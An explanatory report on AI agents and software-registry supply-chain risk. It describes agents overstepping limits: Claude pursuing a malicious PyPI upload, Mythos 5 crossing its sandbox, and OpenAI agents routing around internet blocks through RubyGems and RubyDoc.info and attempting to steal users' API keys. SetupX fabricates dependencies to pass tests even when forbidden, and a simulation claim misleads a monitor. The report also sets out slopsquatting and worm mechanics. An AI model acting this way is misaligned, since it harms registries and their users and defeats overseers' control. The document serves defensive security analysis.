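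By September, Anthropic had conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic is more concerned about the PyPI run than about any of its other incidents.

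Few of the basic facts had changed in the six weeks between the reports. Anthropic had learned more about the 15 systems, but the main difference was in how it interpreted the transcript. In July, it took Claude's remarks about a simulation as the explanation for Claude's actions. The experiments made that explanation hard to defend, since changing what the model wrote about reality had little effect on what it did.

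The September reading is better supported, at least on recklessness, because it doesn't depend on what Claude secretly believed. Even by its own account, Claude saw some chance that the registry was real. It still took more than a thousand actions in pursuit of a plan it had called unacceptable if the registry was real, without ever systematically testing whether it was. The evidence for biased reasoning is a little weaker because it comes partly from answers to follow-up questions and from AI graders whose classifications Anthropic could not fully check. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons of the same grader's output across conditions, such as those in the resampling experiments.

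The operational explanation given in July is accurate but incomplete. A configuration error gave Claude access to the internet, and Anthropic still calls that error the proximate cause. The September assessment found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no contact with other agents. Anthropic considers behaviour like Claude's in this incident unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and the normal safeguards are on.

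That reassurance is reasonable for malicious packages, but not for every unwanted write. In simulated software engineering and data work where the models weren't assigned to hack, Mythos 5 tried to cross its sandbox boundary in 59% of runs when it couldn't otherwise finish the task. Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Where else agents have unlisted rights

A misconfiguration let Claude publish code, which nobody had listed among its permissions, but deliberate internet access can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that UK AISI's testers had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. UK AISI found that the agent had used the connection to propose a malicious change to a public project. Internet access was enough for it to submit code to strangers because GitHub, like PyPI, is open to anyone.

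An agent can also publish code with a much narrower permission. Exame reports, citing Anthropic's guidance, that permission to connect to a host covers the whole host. An agent allowed to install packages from PyPI can therefore usually reach the registration page too.

Safeguards for stored credentials, such as Anthropic's cloud proxy, don't remove the right to publish, because an agent that registers its own account doesn't need anyone else's credentials. OpenAI's read-only setting is more useful, because registering and uploading both require sending data. A short list of permitted hosts might also have stopped Claude, since it had to use an email service as well as PyPI. Such a list protects less well against an agent that already has a mailbox for its work.

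McKerchar advises companies to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents it. For publishing, this means testing what the agent's environment can send and where, instead of relying on the prompt or a list of tokens. Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection with such a test before the run began.

Monitoring can still reveal an access right that nobody listed, but only if the agent's explanation doesn't mislead the monitor. After the incident, Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor that reviews finished sessions. It flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed Claude's reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

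## Code run by services around the registry: OpenAI agents on RubyGems

A package can take effect before any developer installs it, because other services process uploads. Malware scanners do, as Claude's package on PyPI showed. Mirrors normally only store copies, so that people can download packages from somewhere else. Documentation builders turn a package's source code into web pages that explain how to use it, and they may run code from the package.

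In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training published packages to RubyGems and used RubyDoc.info, a separate site that builds documentation, to run the code inside them. The code fetched public pages from the websites of three London councils.

### Two thousand packages in two days

Kitts and colleagues, who investigated the case for the non-profit Nightingale Collective, worked out a timeline from the packages and from RubyGems' announcements:

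| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | The agents upload their first package |
| 11–12 May | They submit more than 2,000 packages |
| 12 May | RubyGems closes sign-ups |
| 13 May | RubyGems reports that the spam has stopped and removes more than 500 packages |
| 16 May | Sign-ups reopen |
| 26–27 May | The agents publish five more packages |
| 18 June | They upload another 83 |

Adlam points out in *RubyGems May Attack* that the 2,000 figure counts submissions and the 500 figure counts removals, not infected users. People with existing accounts could install and publish as usual throughout. Haught, of Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, said at the time that the spam came only from newly registered accounts and that no existing package had been compromised.

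The agents got past RubyGems' email confirmation and created large numbers of accounts, which staff spent hours dealing with. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, RubyGems kept sign-ups closed while it tightened the limits on creating accounts and set up a firewall for the site. It also throttled webhooks, the automatic messages a registry sends to other services when a package changes. The agents had also tried to use webhooks to store data.

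The agents returned twice after sign-ups reopened, in much smaller numbers. The new limits may have restricted them, or they may have had fewer tasks that needed the registry. In June they were looking for a different file, on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website, according to *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026) in the Russian security magazine Xakep.

### How a documentation build fetched council pages

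RubyDoc.info hosts documentation for Ruby packages, called gems. When somebody asks the site to document a gem, its server downloads the gem and builds the pages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* describes an automatic build after every upload, while Xakep and Adlam describe one that starts on request. The difference hardly matters for safety, because an agent that publishes a gem can request the build itself instead of waiting for someone else to do so.

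The build uses a tool called YARD, and a gem's documentation settings can tell YARD to load a Ruby script along the way. That is a feature of the tool, not a bug. Patterson, a core developer of the Ruby language, reviewed the code in September and found that RubyDoc.info ran such scripts in a container with network access. Adlam describes the whole loop, which had four stages:

1. An agent published a gem that contained a script.
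2. A request for documentation made RubyDoc.info build the gem.
3. The build loaded the script, which downloaded pages from the websites of Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth councils.
4. The collected pages went into a new gem, published on RubyGems, where anyone who knew its name could download it.

RubyDoc.info therefore gave the agents a computer with internet access, and RubyGems gave them storage. Only the first half of the loop counts as propagation through publication, because the second half is just storage.

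*GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Socket, found that the code did not spread by itself. One package led to another, a little like a worm, but these scripts came with their own publishing credentials instead of using ones found on infected machines, as a self-spreading package does.

All of this could work without the container failing, because the container separated the script from the rest of the server but allowed it to use the network. Cutting off network access after the gem had downloaded would probably have broken the loop, since a documentation builder mostly needs the files it has already downloaded. The script could still have run calculations on somebody else's machine, but that is a much smaller problem.

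The upload of the results would also have been hard to notice. Edwards observes that, to a network monitor, such an upload closely resembles a developer releasing a new version. The data is in a compressed archive sent over an encrypted connection, so a filter that looks for sensitive words finds nothing. Many companies treat registries as trusted destinations, which makes a registry a convenient place to send data as well as code.

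A registry's own servers also process what people upload. In November 2026, RubyGems fixed a critical flaw in how it handled a gem's metadata, the information that describes its code. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026), anyone with a key that could publish gems could have exploited the flaw. In their own tests, the maintainers combined it with a bug in Ruby and ran code on the server that handles uploads. They checked 29,100 gems published between 5 October and 4 November and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but they can't rule out earlier attempts because their logs don't go back far enough. Nothing connects OpenAI's agents with the flaw.

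A patch fixed the problem in that case. RubyDoc.info's problem is harder to fix because the documentation tool is designed to load such scripts, so the site's operators have to decide what a stranger's script can access while it runs.

### Why the agents took such a roundabout route

The agents probably couldn't download the documents directly from the council websites, although TechRadar assumed they could and was puzzled that they had gone to so much trouble. OpenAI told reporters that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet", which would make little sense if they could already open those websites.

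OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes a similar situation from the same week. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its environment blocked internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a workaround, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the company's internal package proxy. Agents in other, supposedly isolated runs used the same proxy to exchange messages that month.

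An agent that can reach a registry but not a council's website has an obvious reason to get another machine to fetch the page. This is an inference. The agents must have been able to send data to RubyGems, since they created accounts and uploaded gems there, but OpenAI's statement to the press did not explain how they could do that from an environment that kept them off the rest of the web.

### How researchers traced the packages to OpenAI

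When Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September, they had the packages and had spoken to RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. They did not have the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which only OpenAI holds, so they could say much less about why the agents had written the code than about what it did.

Some of their evidence is weak on its own. They ran some of the packages through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, and it classified them as entirely AI-generated. They acknowledge that this points to AI agents in general and not to OpenAI. It isn't strong evidence of agents either, because a human attacker can also ask a model to write the code.

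The package names and metadata are more direct evidence of a link to OpenAI. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". Anyone could have entered these details, but a person trying to frame OpenAI would presumably have wanted somebody to notice, and nobody publicly made the connection for four months.

The best evidence linking the RubyGems agents to OpenAI came from the German wiki that agents had used as a message board, because OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. They also used the same web service to retrieve pages, and 1,397 of the packages mention it. Willison found the resemblance to the wiki agents more convincing than the names or the style of the code.

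According to Xakep, however, the 49 shared files were part of the June activity. The agents in May mostly wanted council documents, which Kitts and colleagues describe only as similar in character to the files that the wiki agents wanted. The evidence linking the May flood to OpenAI was therefore the names, the retrieval methods and the timing. The researchers first saw OpenAI's agents try to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day the flood began. This evidence is good but circumstantial, and it would not have settled the matter if OpenAI had denied the link.

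OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, the company said they had done so to carry out "benign tasks" and retrieve public information. It added that this appeared to have been part of a training run, and that such agents usually get assignments like writing reports or filling in spreadsheets.

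That settles the main question of responsibility, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents published all 2,000 packages. RubyGems said on the same day that it could not tell whether AI agents had created or published the packages. TechRadar wrongly reported in its headline that RubyGems blamed OpenAI, and its article credited RubyGems with the whole investigation, which Kitts and colleagues had carried out. These errors make the registry's own records seem to support a conclusion that RubyGems said it couldn't draw from them.

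### The attempt on users' keys

On 12 May, the agents also tried to obtain API keys belonging to other RubyGems users. "Benign" doesn't fit that attempt, though it is a fair word for looking up council meetings.

The agents were trying to exploit a flaw in how RubyGems handled sign-ins from old versions of its command-line tool. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) explains that the site's content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of web pages close to users, could save the reply to a successful sign-in, which contained the user's new key. For up to an hour, the same server might give that key to somebody else.

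An attacker needed some luck, since a user with an old version had to sign in through the right server at about the right time. But old versions accounted for 18% of command-line sign-ins when RubyGems published the advisory in July, partly because Apple still shipped one with macOS.

A stolen key would have been far more useful than the agents' own accounts, because it could have covered gems that people already install. These older keys never expired and covered every gem their owner controlled. Anyone holding one could publish a new version of a gem or add another owner, but could not alter an existing release. Two-factor authentication for API requests protected users who had turned it on, even if their key leaked.

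It's unclear why the agents tried to get the keys. RubyGems closed sign-ups the same day, so they may just have been trying to keep publishing. But this is a guess, and the attempt may have come before the closure.

RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether it did, but they confirmed with RubyGems that the method could have worked. According to Patterson's review, the agents' code looked for a key in the reply and, if it found none, used a key that was already in the package. A later upload by the same script therefore doesn't prove that a key was stolen.

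RubyGems' finding is reassuring but not conclusive. In its July advisory, RubyGems warned that its logs covered only a recent period and that actions taken with a leaked key were recorded under the rightful owner's name. Only the network address and the software making the request could reveal an intruder. If the logs reached back to May, a search for one day's activity that month is more likely to succeed than a search through the roughly nine years that the flaw may have existed.

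Marshall, a researcher at Truffle Security, reported the same flaw on 6 July, nearly eight weeks after the agents had tried to exploit it. RubyGems fixed it three days later and then revoked every key of the affected type. It also asked owners to check their gems for unfamiliar co-owners and releases, since revoking a key doesn't undo changes already made with it. Nobody at RubyGems seems to have known in July that anyone had tried to use the flaw. If OpenAI had found the attempt in its own records in May and told RubyGems, the flaw could have been fixed about two months sooner.

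### What the packages looked like in May

Before anyone suspected OpenAI, security analysts had to explain why someone would flood RubyGems with public information about council meetings. Edwards named the activity GemStuffer, accurately described how it worked, and noticed that the packages did not seem designed to infect developers' computers.

Their purpose was much harder to judge. Edwards suggested registry spam, an experimental worm, an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how far someone could abuse a registry. The scraper explanation was close to the truth. Edwards also suggested that the attacker might have wanted to show they could attack government systems, which now looks wrong.

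Other accounts of the flood were less accurate. RubyGems first announced it as a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overwhelm the site with traffic. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* named staff as the target in its headline. Hive Pro's *Malicious Ruby Gems Fuel GemStuffer Data Theft Campaign* described a sophisticated operation to steal sensitive government data, although the data was on public websites. Xakep's *Регистрация в RubyGems приостановлена из-за массовой атаки* (2026) reported that Mensfeld, of the RubyGems security team, had a bad feeling that the flood was hiding something more complex but admitted to having no evidence. The attempt to obtain the keys, which came to light in September, partly supports that hunch.

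The analysts were working from the 155 packages and versions Socket was tracking, less than a tenth of what Kitts and colleagues later counted. The Hacker News noted that it was unclear whether GemStuffer and the flood of new accounts were related.

They also interpreted the evidence in ways that suit human attackers. Edwards took one careful choice of file-writing command as a mark of a confident, experienced Ruby programmer, but a language model writes code like that without a programmer's experience. Edwards read the use of three different publishing keys as a deliberate way to keep the campaign going if RubyGems revoked one of them. Several agents working separately, each with its own account, would have left the same trace without planning it. Edwards also advised companies to find out how the scripts had got onto their machines, but the relevant machine was RubyDoc.info's.

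Even an agent's own description of its code is poor evidence of its aim. Willison quotes a comment that describes one script as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, but the script was collecting council papers for what OpenAI calls a benign task. The agent may have meant that its method was abusive, or it may have been imitating the way such scripts usually look. The agent's reasoning, which could help settle this, is in OpenAI's records.

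RubyGems did not need to know the aim to respond well. Closing sign-ups, deleting the packages and blocking the accounts would have been sensible against spammers, spies or a confused research tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-8208* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists one of the "oai" packages as malicious code. The entry does not give the package's purpose, but the listing is enough for somebody deciding whether to install it.

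The publisher's aim matters more for deciding what to do next. Three councils would want to know whether somebody was preparing to attack them. A registry would want to know whether the flood of packages will return and whom to ask to stop it. There is often nobody to ask when the spammer is human, but here one company could have switched off the source. Nobody could have answered these questions from the packages alone in May, and the packages may be less reliable evidence now, because since September anyone can put "oai" in a malicious package's name to try to pass it off as a harmless accident.

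The agents' developer is therefore the best source on what they were doing, if it investigates and tells the people affected. Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison saw two possible explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it had found it and kept quiet. OpenAI said in September that it was in touch with RubyGems. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI has since notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and it expects its review of past activity to take several months.

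## Invented package names and the attackers who register them

Claude's plan on PyPI depended on a package name already listed in an exercise's setup instructions. Language models accidentally create similar openings for attackers when they refer to packages that don't exist, an error called package hallucination. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these invented names so that anyone who installs the package the model named gets the attacker's code.

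According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it. The word is a play on "typosquatting", an older attack that relies on people mistyping package names.

### How slopsquatting differs from older attacks

| Attack | Name the attacker registers | Why somebody installs it |
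|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A misspelling of a real package's name | A person mistypes or misreads the name |
| Dependency confusion | The name of a company's private package | The installer prefers the public package to the private one |
| Slopsquatting | A name that a language model invents | A person or an agent follows the model's output |

Typosquatting worked well long before coding agents existed. For a 2016 master's thesis, Nikolai Tschacher counted 45,334 installations of misspelt packages in two weeks, according to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026). Bagmar and Saraf gave current coding agents projects whose documentation contained misspelt package names. The agents caught obvious misspellings, such as `tranformers`, in nearly every run, but missed plausible variants more often. Cursor, a coding tool, installed packages with names like `azurecore`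 instead of `azure-core` in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them every time.

In a dependency confusion attack, an outsider publishes a package under the exact name of a company's internal package, rather than a misspelling. Alex Birsan made the attack widely known in 2021 by using it to get his code into Apple, Microsoft and other companies. It exploits the way some installers combine registries. If a company configures pip to check a private registry as well as PyPI, pip compares the versions on both and takes the highest. An outsider who learns a private package's name can therefore publish a package with that name and a very high version number on PyPI, and pip will install the outsider's code on the company's machines.

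Dependency confusion uses the name of a real package, so the attacker has to discover that name, perhaps from a leaked file. A slopsquatter can get invented names by asking a model the questions that programmers ask.

### Why models invent names

A language model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by predicting a likely continuation. It can't check the name against a registry unless it has a tool for looking names up. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that models often join familiar fragments into a plausible new name, especially when a task calls for new or obscure technology. They also borrow names from other programming languages.

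Python adds another source of error because the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package that provides it. Programmers import `sklearn`, for example, but the package is `scikit-learn`. People confuse the two names too. Bagmar and Saraf note that a placeholder package called `sklearn` gets about 1.7 million downloads a month, although it tells users to install `scikit-learn` instead.

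Many invented names are the model's most likely answer rather than random noise. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) restricted models to their more probable word fragments, and the rate of invented names rose slightly.

Whether a model repeats its invented names matters to an attacker, who has to register a name before somebody tries to install it. Suppose model A invents a package in 100 of 1,000 answers, with a different name each time, and model B does so in 10, always with the same name. A is wrong ten times as often, but its past answers don't help the attacker predict the next name. With B, the attacker could cover all ten mistakes by registering one name.

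### The baseline on older models

The study by Spracklen and colleagues, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is the standard reference for how often models invent packages. It used three commercial GPT models and 13 open-source ones to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

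The researchers collected package names from install commands in the code. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the task needed. They then compared the names with full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

The models invented 440,445 (19.7%) of 2.23 million package references, using 205,474 distinct names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of their references on average and open-source models 21.7%, so the overall figure mostly reflects the open-source models, which produced most of the references. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

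The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never again in 39%. Many invented names are therefore highly predictable, and an attacker can identify them by repeating the prompt a few times. However, the test used identical prompts, and two developers with the same problem will rarely phrase it the same way, so the 43% is probably higher than the share of names that would recur for different users.

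Most of the distinct invented names (81%) were unique to the model that produced them, so an attacker who registers a name that one model invents often won't reach another model's users. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so an attacker working from a list of likely misspellings would miss most of them.

Spracklen and colleagues then tried to reduce the rate in two of the open-source models:

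| Method | Invented names, DeepSeek 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Adding relevant real packages to the prompt | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Asking the model to check its own answer | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Further training on answers with only real packages | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Asking each model to check its own package names helped DeepSeek more than CodeLlama, because CodeLlama tended to accept almost any name as valid. Further training worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, DeepSeek's share of correct solutions fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. The study's abstract says that its methods maintain code quality, which is hard to reconcile with the halving of DeepSeek's score.

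A simpler idea is to reject any name that isn't on the registry's list of packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) builds this kind of check into the model's generation process and aims to prevent invented names altogether. That would stop many failed installs, but Spracklen and colleagues had already explained that such a list is a poor defence against attackers, because an invented name appears on it once an attacker registers the package.

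### Where rates stand now

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) has the best recent measurement of models working from memory. Churilov ran Spracklen's prompts on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models produced 199,840 answers, and Churilov checked the package names in them against the live registries in November.

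The five models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among leading models. All five had higher rates than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the earlier study.

That comparison is loose because the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the models to list packages, whereas Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements in the answers. A model might make more mistakes in one situation than in the other. The rates also depend on how invented names are counted. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper, since corrected, gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because Churilov had counted correct imports like `sklearn` as invented packages.

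All five models invented the same 104 package names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but, by Churilov's counts, about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every provider in the study. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from tutorials that refer to packages by informal names.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that when smaller models that people run on their own computers produced wrong package names, half of those names already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Checking only whether a package exists would have missed those mistakes. However, the prompts included deliberate bait, and a low-quality package is not necessarily malicious.

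### Agents that can look names up

Churilov left out agents that can search for a package before installing it, which should invent fewer names. Park tested this in 2025 and found that coding agents invented roughly half as many names as models without tools. Cursor, using live web search and up-to-date documentation, invented even fewer, though it still made occasional mistakes.

The size of that improvement is doubtful. Park ran the agents by hand on only ten tasks, chosen because the models without tools had done worst on them. Some of those results must have been bad luck, so almost any second attempt would have looked better.

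*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has much more data on searching, but for code repository addresses instead of package names. The researchers asked coding agents to download projects by name, so the agents had to work out the owner's username. In 1,381 runs with Cursor's command-line tool, the agent skipped the web search about a third of the time. It got the address right in 93.4% of the runs where it searched and wrong in 99.1% of the runs where it didn't.

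Package names are much easier to guess than the usernames of new projects' owners, so these error rates don't apply to them. The more useful finding is that a search tool helps only if the agent decides to use it, and small changes to the request can affect that decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched when told to clone a project but usually did when asked to print the command for cloning, while Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite.

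An agent that finds a package may also fail to check who made it. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) ran 1,920 trials in which AI assistants installed research software, most of it with signatures or other evidence of origin attached. The assistants opened any of this evidence in only nine trials and never verified it. They were installing from a copy of the project they had already received, which may have seemed to need less checking than an unknown package. But nothing in the results suggests that an agent would check who registered an invented name it found on PyPI.

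When models work from memory, about 4 or 5% of the packages they mention are invented. The rate is almost certainly lower for agents that search, but nobody seems to have measured it for current agents on a comparable scale.

### How react-codeshift spread without a package

On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 agent skills to a public GitHub repository. Skills are files that instruct an agent how to do a particular kind of task. A language model had written these, apparently without human review, and at least two told agents to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist. The model seems to have combined the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

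*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, which Eriksen wrote for the security company Aikido, traces how the name spread. Other people copied the repository, and about a hundred of them left the file in its original location. One user added the file to more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, 237 repositories referred to it.

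The skills used npx, a tool that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. npx asks for confirmation first, but an agent can confirm. The package got about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to mirrors and scanners, and then between one and four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills, which is plausible because empty packages usually get no downloads after the first day. But the published figures cover only 12 downloads over the next five days, and they can't be used to tell whether each came from an agent, a curious person or a late scanner.

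For three months, people had published only text containing this name, and no code under it. Anyone who registered the name could have run code on the machines of whoever followed that text. The attacker wouldn't have needed access to any of the 237 repositories, because registering the name would have made their harmless files dangerous without any edits.

Copying also weakens the argument that a name has to recur to be useful to attackers. A name that a model invents once can keep spreading if it is in a file that people copy, whereas a name in a chat is gone when the chat ends unless the model invents it again.

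An invented package name had already appeared in ordinary documentation. The researcher Lanyado registered a harmless package as `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept inventing, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Aikido reports that the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the invented install command into the README, or introductory page, of one of its public repositories.

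*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that an attacker can use a malicious skill to steer a coding agent towards a dependency of the attacker's choice, rather than waiting for an agent to invent a package name. React-codeshift spread to 237 repositories, but Eriksen found no major projects among them.

### How many bad installs could this cause?

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers: the installs per day in which a model supplied the package name, the share of those names that are invented, and the share of invented names that an attacker has registered. Assume the following:

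- **Installs:** 1,000,000 a day across all users. This is a made-up round number.
- **Invented names:** 4%, which is within Churilov's range for models without search.
- **Registered by an attacker:** 1%. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and this assumes that all of them were attackers.

That gives 1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 400 bad installs a day. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

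| Change | Calculation | Bad installs a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 × 4% × 1% | 400 |
| Only the one registration known to have carried malware counts | 1,000,000 × 4% × 0.04% | 16 |
| Agents search for the right package and avoid nine in ten inventions | 1,000,000 × 0.4% × 1% | 40 |
| An attacker holds the names behind 10% of invented mentions | 1,000,000 × 4% × 10% | 4,000 |

The last row shows why an attacker would choose names carefully. At their average frequency, about 25 of Churilov's 104 shared names would make up 10% of the invented mentions. The attacker might not be able to register them all, because registries refuse some names. PyPI told Churilov that only 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names on an earlier list could be registered under its rules.

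Checking only whether a package exists would not prevent any of the 400 installs. It would block the other 39,600 installs of invented names, but those would have failed anyway.

The first assumption is the weakest. Most installs fetch packages that a project already lists, so the model doesn't have to recall their names. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 code changes proposed by agents added a new dependency. If we assume a million coding jobs instead of a million installs, and 1.3% of them add one package each, the estimate falls from 400 to about five. Five may be too low, because a proposed change doesn't show packages that the agent installed along the way or ran once with npx.

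### Are attackers doing this?

Most of the well-known cases are demonstrations. Lanyado and Eriksen both published harmless packages, and Spira and colleagues registered an invented username on GitHub to test their own agents. TechRadar's headline, *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware*, describes attacks under way, but the article calls the threat theoretical and reports no confirmed cases.

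Park gives `ccxt-mexc-futures`, a malicious package on PyPI, as a real example. The name alone doesn't show that the attacker got it from a model, because either a model or a person could invent a plausible name like this.

Churilov has the best evidence of malicious use. After the models invented one npm package name, somebody registered it with malware, and npm removed the package. This fits slopsquatting, but it could be a coincidence, because Churilov didn't establish why the attacker chose that name. Churilov also didn't establish whether anyone installed the package.

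Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the test. These are weaker evidence because the malware came first. The attackers may have been typosquatting, and the models may have learned some of the names from data that mentioned the malicious packages. The names are still a risk if a registry lets someone reuse them.

Churilov could test whether attackers look for such names because the list of names that all the models invented was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. In that time, people registered one of the 104 names on the list, with an empty package, and 24 of the 2,178 names that had stayed private. Both rates are about 1%, so publishing the list had no visible effect. But few attackers may have known about the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads, and the study was large enough to detect only a large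 increase.

There are good reasons not to worry much about slopsquatting. Nobody seems to have documented a victim, agents seldom add new packages, and those that search invent fewer names. An attacker also has better options than registering an invented name, which reaches only people whose model makes up that same name. A stolen credential for a popular package gives access to everyone who already installs it.

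A company that finds malware on a developer's machine can identify the package, but it would need the developer's chat or the agent's log to learn that a model had made up the name. Slopsquatting could therefore be recorded as typosquatting in incident reports. Slopsquatting is also cheap, since Churilov spent about $1,160 querying the models and registering a name is free.

Registries could help settle the question. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) points out that their logs record requests for packages that don't exist, which could reveal the names that models keep inventing. Registries would have to handle those logs carefully, because they probably also contain the names of companies' private packages, which attackers need for dependency confusion.

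The current evidence supports the sceptics on the scale of slopsquatting. Researchers have shown repeatedly that it works, but very few cases of criminals using it have been confirmed.

### When an agent fills the gap itself

An AI agent can carry out any part of a slopsquatting attack, though most accounts describe a model inventing a package name and a human attacker registering it. A model supplied the name `react-codeshift`, other agents probably followed it, and Claude tried to register a name that was missing from PyPI for its own attack.

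An agent may also write a substitute for a missing package without meaning any harm. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) asked agents to set up projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get. In one set of 16 runs, an agent tool called SetupX wrote its own substitute every time, which made the project's tests pass. When the prompt explicitly forbade this, SetupX still did it in 15 of 24 runs.

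These substitutes stayed on the test machine. An agent with the same habit and access to a registry could publish its substitute under the missing name to make the install command work. Anyone else whose instructions contained that name could then install the package. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

Matter got better results by giving an agent both the rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. With a simple agent built for the study, neither of the two models tested wrote a substitute in any of 16 runs. In Repo2Run, an existing tool, the same approach worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

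## Stolen publishing credentials and packages that spread themselves

An attacker who steals the publishing credential for a popular package can use it to get more credentials, because some of the machines that install the attacker's release will also hold publishing credentials.

A self-spreading package is a malicious package that automatically uses publishing credentials found on infected machines to release more malicious packages. Security researchers usually call it a worm, after older programs that copied themselves from computer to computer.

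Microsoft describes the cycle in its analysis of ChainDrop, a worm that spread through npm on 4 August 2026:

1. A developer's machine or a build server installs a malicious release, and code in it runs during the installation.
2. The code searches the machine for credentials, including npm publishing tokens.
3. If it finds a token that can publish, it looks up which packages the token's owner controls.
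4. It adds itself to the newest version of each package, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result under the owner's name.
5. Other machines install those releases as routine updates, and the cycle starts again.

The attacker doesn't have to choose the next victim or know who it is. The altered packages still work because the worm doesn't change their original code, so a developer who installs one may not notice anything.

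### A reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one infected person infects. A similar number for packages is the average number of further malicious packages that one malicious package produces:

R = installs during exposure × share where the code runs × share holding a usable credential × packages per credential

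Suppose 200 machines install a bad release before the registry removes it. The code runs on 80% of them, 5% of those machines hold a publishing credential, and each credential covers three packages. The average number of new packages infected by each bad release is then R = 200 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 3 = 24. If only two machines install the release, R is 0.24, and the worm will probably die out.

| Change to the example | Calculation | R |
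|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 3 | 24 |
| Only two machines install the release | 2 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 3 | 0.24 |
| Only one machine in 1,000 holds a usable credential | 200 × 0.8 × 0.001 × 3 | 0.48 |
| Two machines install it, but each credential covers 29 packages | 2 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 29 | 2.32 |

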